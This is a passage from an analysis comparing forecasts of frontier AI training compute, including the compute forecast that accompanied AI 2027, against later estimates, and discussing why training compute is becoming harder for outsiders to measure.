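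It is too early to judge the 2030 figure. Training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030 if it grew 3.3× a year from Grok 4's level, and the scenario with improving chips and capped runs ends up at almost exactly that figure. The forecast looks cautious on power. It implied that the best-supplied company would have about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States in 2030. OpenAI now plans to have at least that much in 2027, though such plans often slip.

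A more aggressive forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow by 2.25× a year and the leading company's share by 1.5× a year, so that company's compute would grow by 3.4× a year. The table compares some of the forecast's figures with later estimates.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
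|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20.2 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Leading company's average compute in 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1 million | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| Largest run ending by mid-2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Largest run ending by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | About 1.3 × 10²⁷ (undisclosed) |

The figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, which gives about 10²⁷ as a reasonable guess for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The calculation assumes three months of 8-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation on 300 megawatts of chips.

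Dean got the number of chips and the leading company's share of them about right. The training runs he predicted were too large because he assumed that the company would give 40 per cent of its compute to training runs, and that one model after another would use nearly all of that 40 per cent. OpenAI instead chose to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that OpenAI had found it could gain more by improving a smaller model after pretraining, and had neither the time nor the spare compute to do the same with a larger one.

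Dean thought OpenAI's largest run in 2024 could not have used much more than 100,000 H100s, because the company rented from at least three providers and probably lacked good enough links between their data centres. The AI 2027 scenario nevertheless gives OpenBrain a nationwide network of campuses with 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power, joined by billions of dollars' worth of fibre so that they work almost as if they were next door to each other. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a few billion dollars is a realistic price for such a network. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's sites could work together this closely, but its training runs fell short of the forecast for other reasons before this could limit them.

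*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that overall progress ran at 58 to 66 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project, which wrote both, now expects growth in training compute to slow.

Other forecasts have put large training runs too late. You's forecast in late 2025 was that there would be no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, partly because every company except xAI would have to spread such a run over several sites, which Transformer's article calls less efficient. If the estimate for Mythos is right, Anthropic did a run of that size about a year earlier than forecast.

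*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a more recent projection, gives a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. This is between the 3.6 × 10²⁸ that the full trend from Grok 4 gives by the middle of that year and the 1.0 × 10²⁸ from the trend with fixed run length. The same paper projects that the 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much training data as is available, and more chips or sites would not fix that shortage.

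### Runs that outsiders can't measure

The largest known training run has barely grown in almost two years. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Grok 4's figure is only 9 per cent higher, and Epoch AI has listed no larger one since. Taken literally, this would mean that growth had stopped. The 4.17× trend would have reached about 3.8 × 10²⁷ by now.

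The more likely explanation is that developers no longer disclose enough to estimate training compute. In the prospectus for its share sale, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May 2026 but gave no compute figure. Half a million H100-equivalents would produce 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, but how much of the site the run used is unknown.

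When hardware details are unavailable, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is tolerable for a long-range forecast, since an error of that size in the starting point moves every later date by only about seven months. But Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models score higher partly because they use more compute while answering, so their scores are a poor guide to their training compute. Epoch AI's list has no training compute figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

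The shift to reinforcement learning also makes it less clear which compute to count as training. For INTELLECT-2, including the compute that generated the model's attempts makes the total for the reinforcement learning stage five times as large, a difference equal to more than a year of trend growth. The choice also affects estimates of how far multi-site training has come, since most of the distant chips only generate attempts.

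Training compute is becoming harder to estimate from hardware. Such estimates work best when a run fills one known cluster for a known time, as Llama 3's training run did. When a run uses several sites, some rented and some shared with other customers, satellite images and power permits can show how many chips each site holds, but not which chips were used to train the model.
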